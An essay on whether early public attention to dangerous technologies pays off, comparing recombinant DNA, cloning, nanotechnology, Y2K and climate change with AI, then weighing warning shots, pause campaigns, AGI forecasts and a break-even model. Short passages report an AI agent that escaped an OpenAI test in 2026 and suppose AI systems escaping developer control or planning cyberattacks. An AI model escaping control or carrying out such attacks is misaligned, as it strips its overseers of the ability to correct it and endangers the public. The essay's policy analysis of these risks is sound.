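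Sceptics of the Y2K repairs have one good argument, which is that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less and also had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin concluded that much of the spending in countries such as Australia was wasteful, and that many systems could have been fixed after they failed. But late starters also depended less on computers in some industries, and they could use software that American companies had already corrected. Some of the money was surely wasted, but the danger was real, because programmers found and fixed many errors, including some in banks and power companies that would have been expensive to discover on 1 January 2000.

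A successful warning can be remembered as a false alarm because the public never sees the disaster it helped prevent. Politicians who fund prevention are therefore unlikely to get much gratitude.

### Climate change after 1988

On 23 June 1988, during a heatwave, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the world was getting warmer and that the cause was not natural variation. The story made front pages, although most of the harm he worried about was decades away.

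Governments responded quickly. They set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 to review the science, and they signed a UN climate treaty in 1992. The treaty set no binding limits on emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set them for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any deal that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 and lobbied against binding cuts for more than a decade.

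Twenty years after Hansen's testimony, annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels had risen by more than 40%. American opinion had also split by party. In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of warming had begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

The early start did some good. The panel's reports gave later negotiators an agreed body of evidence, and in 2008 Britain passed a law with binding emissions targets. But the attention in 1988 led to institutions much sooner than to emissions cuts.

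### What the better outcomes had in common

Four conditions might explain why some of these episodes went better than others: a small group of experts who can act together, a rule that imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, a clear test of harm, and weak commercial opposition.

| Case | Small expert group | Cheap, reversible rule | Clear test of harm | Weak commercial opposition | Twenty years on |
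|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes, after 1978 | Mostly | Mostly | No documented harm, most rules relaxed |
| Human cloning | Fairly small | Cheap, but harder to reverse | Yes | Yes | No known attempt |
| Nanotechnology | No | Hardly any rule | Not for grey goo | Partly | No grey goo, slow rules for particles |
| Year 2000 problem | No | No | Yes | Yes | Few failures, remembered as a hoax |
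| Climate change | No | No | Yes, but slow | No | Emissions much higher |

The response to the Year 2000 problem went well even though it met only two of the conditions. Thousands of organisations had to act, and the work was expensive. But anyone could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke, and a bank that ignored the bug stood to lose its own money. A clear test and companies with reasons to cooperate may matter more than a small community or a rule that is cheap to follow.

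Five famous cases only suggest this, and hindsight makes the pattern look tidier than it is. In 1975 nobody knew that recombinant DNA would prove safe. Three of the feared disasters never came close to happening, so most of the good results may be luck. There is also no comparison list of technologies that drew no early attention. Some of those must have been harmless, but others, such as chlorofluorocarbons, were not. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before two chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Including such cases might make early attention look better.

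### How AI compares

AI meets the first condition only in part. A few companies train the most capable models, and in September 2026 several of their leaders endorsed slower development within days of one another. But Berg's letter and the 2023 call to pause AI had very different results. Berg and his co-signers asked for a halt to two specific kinds of experiment, which they and their colleagues were about to do, while the 2023 letter asked for a general halt from companies that mostly hadn't signed it. Biologists also depended on NIH grants, whereas the leading AI companies raise their own money, so a government agency can't make them comply by threatening to withdraw funding.

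When Grace compared AI with recombinant DNA in 2015, she thought concern about recombinant DNA had more support from prominent scientists in the field than concern about AI did. Expert concern about AI has grown, and hundreds of AI scientists have signed warnings about extinction since 2023.

The cost of a rule depends on what it requires. Publishing a safety framework costs a large developer little, while waiting for a licence could cost it months of sales. Revising rules may be harder for AI than it was for biology, because almost every change to the NIH guidelines after 1978 loosened them, as the scientists wanted. If AI becomes more dangerous, governments will have to tighten their rules against the wishes of many companies they regulate, and an easy revision procedure won't remove that resistance.

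The harms of AI are hard to test for. Researchers can measure whether a model can break into a computer, but they have no agreed way to show that it won't escape its developers' control. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* was much the same organism in 1981 as in 1974, so evidence about its safety accumulated. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a reassuring result for last year's model may be little evidence that the next one is safe.

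AI differs most from the successful cases in its commercial interests. Boyer started Genentech with a young venture capitalist and got $100,000 from an investment firm in 1976, after the biologists had ended their pause. AI companies were already worth a great deal when lawmakers wrote the first frontier rules, and many of their investors now spend heavily on elections. Some developers may come to value settled rules, as Biogen did in Cambridge, but Cambridge's rules let companies do nearly everything they wanted. A limit on how fast AI improves would restrict AI companies' main product, as climate policy did for coal.

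## Would it have been better for attention to come later?

We can't tell from recombinant DNA, cloning or climate change what would have happened if the public had noticed them later. Some people who worry about AI wish public attention had come later. They expect a frightening accident to create more political will than warnings ever could, and they would rather hold back their proposals until one happens. Whether they are right depends largely on how soon very powerful AI arrives, and forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades.

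### The case for waiting for a shock

After an accident like the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, legislators know what went wrong, have the support of frightened voters, and can point to victims when companies complain about the cost. Legislators who act before any accident have to guess at the danger, and may waste their influence if they guess wrong.

Engineers learn from accidents too. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Apollo 1, whose crew died in a fire during a 1967 launch simulation. NASA understood its spacecraft well enough to work out the probable causes, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect AI companies to learn as much from a disaster. Companies train their models instead of designing them part by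 part, so they can't trace bad behaviour to its cause the way NASA traced the fire to damaged wiring.

Some supporters of a pause in AI development don't want it yet. *AI pause the case for ASAP* (Katja Grace, 2026) lists their reasons. Safety researchers would have the most capable AI to work with if the pause came at the last possible moment. Advocates may have only enough political credit for a pause of a few months, which they would waste by pausing now. If governments paused AI and it then seemed harmless, the public might turn against safety measures in general, which is the cry-wolf argument with an economic cost added. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) describes people who would wait until AI reaches human level because they don't expect it to be catastrophically dangerous before then.

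Grace doubts all of this. Governments can't stop an industry as soon as they decide to, so development would continue while they worked out how. She also thinks a first pause would make a second one easier, because the systems for pausing would already exist and people would have seen that a pause was possible.

Her readers disagreed about whether an early pause would make a later one more likely. One cited the COVID-19 lockdowns, which many people came to resent and which opponents have since had years to organise against. Another put the odds at about even, since a pause while the risk was low might let China catch up. No government has ever paused frontier AI development, so neither side has much evidence.

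### Shocks that wake nobody

Leicht's early 2025 essay *Against Wake-Up Calls* compares waiting for a shock with building the Maginot Line. France saw Germany becoming more aggressive in the 1930s and responded by finishing a line of fortifications. In 1940 the German army went around it. France had enough warning but prepared for the wrong kind of attack.

He thinks some of AI's largest effects may never produce a shock. If AI replaces workers gradually, consulting and software firms will hire slightly fewer graduates each year, and no single month will be bad enough to make headlines. Safeguards could also prevent the small disasters that might have served as warnings. If safeguards stop ordinary troublemakers, the first people to get past them may be a determined group that can do enormous harm.

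He thinks near-misses don't help much either. Suppose a model gives someone almost correct instructions for making a pathogen, or a supplier becomes suspicious at the last minute and refuses an order. Specialists would cite the case in their presentations, but few voters would hear of it.

After a disaster, investigators may establish AI's role too late to influence the policy response. A cyberattack planned by an AI can look like the work of skilled criminals, so politicians would tighten the rules on computer security but not on AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) cites a cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026. When the essay appeared, nobody had confirmed whether the attackers had used AI. Leicht therefore wants policy organisations to identify AI's role in disasters much faster, because the opportunity to change policy begins when the harm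 occurs.

Finally, the first big shock might concern a minor danger. A faked video of a senior official could set off a stock market panic, and politicians would respond with rules on fake videos. Leicht thinks a country gets "only one shot" at this, because politicians will have taken positions and passed laws after the first shock, so a second one would change fewer minds.

The events of 2026 support him only partly. The agent that escaped from OpenAI's test in July did little lasting harm that anyone reported, yet members of Congress introduced bills within days. People also learned quickly that AI was responsible, but only because OpenAI admitted it, which a criminal gang would not have done. "Only one shot" looks too strong, because ChatGPT was the first shock for most politicians, and many changed their positions during the following three years, Trump within a few weeks.

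*Warning shots for AI existential risk* goes through several possible shocks and asks whether each would lead governments to restrain AI. To do so, an event has to come early enough, happen suddenly, surprise people, and make a strong impression. People must also blame AI for it and want less AI as a result, and someone needs to have a policy ready. Each of the candidates could fail in at least one way:

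| Possible shock | Why it might not lead to limits on AI |
|---|---|
| A pandemic that AI helped someone start | Investigators might never trace it to AI, and people might want more AI to fight the next one |
| Armies using AI to command forces | Much of it is secret, it has come gradually, and armies see an advantage |
| Armed robots controlling crowds | The public might blame the police or the robots' makers |
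| A cyberattack on power or water | People half expect it, and might blame a foreign enemy or demand AI defences |

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive and learn from. Any survivable disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could argue that the solution was a smarter system. They also point out that governments did not ban the riskiest virus research after COVID-19, although many experts thought a laboratory leak might have caused the pandemic.

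*Preparing for a warning shot* is more optimistic that a useful warning will come. Early arguments about AI safety often assumed that systems would quickly go from seemingly fine to catastrophic. That assumption looks weaker now that models are good at some things and bad at others, and progress may be slower than people once feared. But the essay says that almost nobody is planning what to do when a warning comes.

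The main weakness in the case for waiting is that a shock helps those who have already prepared for it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some American officials already wanted to. People who say nothing about AI until a disaster may find that others already have a more developed plan.

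### Who has to be alarmed?

Preparing for a shock need not involve the whole public. In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (2023), Guest explains that a risk awareness moment, when concern about AI makes extreme measures possible, can happen among a small group. He counts measures as extreme if they are burdensome, such as those that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Under his definition, the alarm can come from an accident or a book, and it can arise suddenly or build up.

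Who needs to be alarmed depends on the measure. For a safety agreement between companies, it may be enough for their leaders to be alarmed. A national law requires people in government to be alarmed, and perhaps voters too.

In 2026 a few officials and executives took major steps without waiting for voters. The Commerce Department reportedly used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, and some of Grace's readers saw this as evidence that the government could very quickly halt development at the large American laboratories if it wanted to. Others replied that blocking a model's release does not stop a company from developing the next one in private.

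Public support probably matters more for measures that are expensive, last for years and need votes. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe a conference that their campaign group, PauseAI, held at the European Parliament. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a politician who accepts the danger may still do nothing, because acting would use up political capital and few voters are asking for action.

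PauseAI's campaigners think an international pause needs five things: a visible public mandate, agreement among elites that pausing is responsible, political will in several major countries, a technical plan, and people who can turn a sudden event into political action. PauseAI hopes to help with the mandate, the political will and the response to events. It leaves elite agreement and the technical plan mostly to experts and policy organisations. So even by the campaigners' own account, a treaty would need much more than public alarm.

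Guest explains that the United States and China might both want to limit the training of powerful models and still fail to agree on a treaty, because each would fear that the other was cheating. Public pressure could make leaders try harder to reach a deal, but it would not help them check whether the other side was complying.

### What the campaigners say

The groups that want a pause or a ban think waiting is too dangerous. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. About two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Miotti (2026) wrote in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that "instead of waiting for another warning shot, governments need to act now". *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, by another campaigner, argues that "regulation cannot be written in blood alone" and calls it awful to hope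 for a disaster. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, likewise argues that governments should "prevent the development of superintelligence outright".

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* (2025) proposes to write suitable policies and then "inform every relevant person in the democratic process". ControlAI sees ignorance as the main obstacle. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour advise, "Just tell the truth!" They report that ControlAI has met lawmakers more than 300 times, and that most of those lawmakers had never heard anyone explain the risk of extinction.

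They want awareness to be widespread because a ban would require a government to give up economic and military advantages, and it would ignore a demand for this from one small faction. They also want awareness to be specific. Vague dislike of AI is "sometimes actively harmful", they write, because it leads to half-measures that don't prevent superintelligence. The data center bans of November 2026 are roughly the kind of half-measure they mean.

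Miotti and colleagues expect less opposition than other political campaigns face, because "approximately no one wants to die" from a superintelligence. That is true, but people disagree about whether a superintelligence would kill them, and Trump has called such fears a hoax. Messages about extinction also came last in the experiment by Trippenbach and colleagues, though ControlAI may still be right that talking privately with a lawmaker works better than a line in a survey.

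ControlAI estimates that $50 million a year would give it about a 10% chance of achieving a ban, and $500 million about 30%. These are guesses, and ControlAI is asking for money, so it has a reason to present awareness as cheap and decisive, although a 10% chance of success is a modest claim.

PauseAI's argument is more about preparation. Da Rui and Fournes expect a major event to bring in far more people than a movement's regular members. They think only an existing organisation could turn that sudden opportunity into political change, because the ability to do so "has to exist before the window opens". PauseAI had spent only about $600,000 since 2023, and protests played little part in the alarm of September 2026. Either the movement was still too small to matter, or Washington could respond without one.

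MIRI has also turned to the public. Its chief executive, promoting an advertising campaign in November 2026, said that "the public never agreed to the risks that come with" superintelligence. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, objected that the advertisement neither defined superintelligence nor explained why it would kill anyone, and that viewers might confuse the term with Trump's new name for AI. So a campaign can reach many people and still leave them with the vague unease that ControlAI warns about.

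### How soon might it matter?

If decisive AI systems arrive in a few years, the rules and institutions built now may be the only ones in place. But if the systems take forty years, most of today's rules will be obsolete, and the politicians who used up their credibility promoting them will have retired.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on one of its regular surveys of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events), run from 20 April to 11 May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree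 before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

Staff at Anthropic expect much faster AI progress than the American public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,334 of them with 10,980 American adults in August. 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. When Sacher and colleagues put people's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for American economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

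Anthropic's staff may know something that outsiders don't, because they use the newest models all day. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of American adults said a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI. But the staff also chose to work at an AI company, write a lot of software, and benefit if investors expect rapid progress. Their experience may not generalize to hospitals or law firms.

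Forecasts have also been unstable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracked a set of public forecasters, who mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reported that the group's dates had moved slightly earlier still.

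Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts also raised their estimates of how much AI would matter by 2040. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. METR, a group that tests AI models, reported on 8 May, before the survey closed, that one model had reached 3.1 hours.

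### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how much depends on these dates. Let q be the chance that decisive systems arrive while early rules still matter. B is the benefit of having those rules if they do, and L is the loss from bad rules and spent credibility if they don't. Early attention pays when

qB > (1 − q)L, which is the same as q > L / (B + L).

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 10 and L is 4. Only their ratio matters. The break-even point is then 4/14, or about 0.29. If governments write rules they can easily revise, a mistake might do half as much damage. That would reduce L to 2 and the break-even point to 2/12, or about 0.17.

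The Forecasting Research Institute's experts don't estimate q, but if early rules matter until about 2040, their answers suggest a range of roughly 0.20 to 0.35. An 80% chance of AGI this century, times a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 if it comes this century, gives 0.20. The experts also gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, which is closer than AGI to Karnofsky's idea of transformative AI.

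| q | Expected benefit, qB | Expected loss if L = 4 | Expected loss if L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.35 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

With rigid rules, early attention does net harm if q is 0.20 and net good if q is 0.35, so the same experts' answers to two questions lead to opposite conclusions. With revisable rules, it does net good at both values. Making rules easier to revise may therefore be more useful than arguing about dates, as long as someone actually revises them. Anyone who agrees with Anthropic's staff would probably choose a much higher q, and early attention would then do net good by a wide margin.

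Campaigners would object that B is far too small, since they are trying to prevent everyone's death. If B is 1,000 and L is still 4, early attention is worthwhile whenever q is above 0.4%. But B has to be multiplied by the chance that the rules work. With ControlAI's own 10% chance of success, B falls to 100 and the break-even point rises to about 4%. L might also be much larger, because if a false alarm now means that nobody listens when the real danger comes, the loss could include human extinction. If B and L grow by the same factor, the break-even point stays the same.

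The model leaves out a lot. Early rules can be useful even if decisive systems come late. California's failed bill, for example, was useful for the laws that followed it. Early rules can also do harm even if the systems come soon. Attention may also change q. Alarm about powerful AI might make rivals hurry to build it first, while a successful campaign for a pause would slow them down. And no one chose when the public noticed AI. People noticed because OpenAI released a product they liked, so campaigners could only decide what to do with the attention.

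Above all, the model treats the present as the only chance to act, but policy windows can reopen. One opened in 2023 and another in 2026. Suppose a government that does nothing now has an even chance of getting another equally good window before decisive systems arrive. Acting now then gains only half as much, so B falls from 10 to 5. The break-even point rises from 0.29 to 0.44 with rigid rules, and from 0.17 to 0.29 with revisable ones. Credibility can also recover, which would reduce L and bring the break-even point back down.

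A new political opportunity would be less useful if the technology had become harder to control in the meantime. In the magazine Persuasion, Miotti argues that governments can monitor the development of superintelligence today because it would take an enormous industrial effort. Better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could change that within a few years, and eventually even terrorist groups might be able to build such a system. If he is right, a government that waited for the next opportunity might have no practical way to enforce a ban, even with all the public support it needed.
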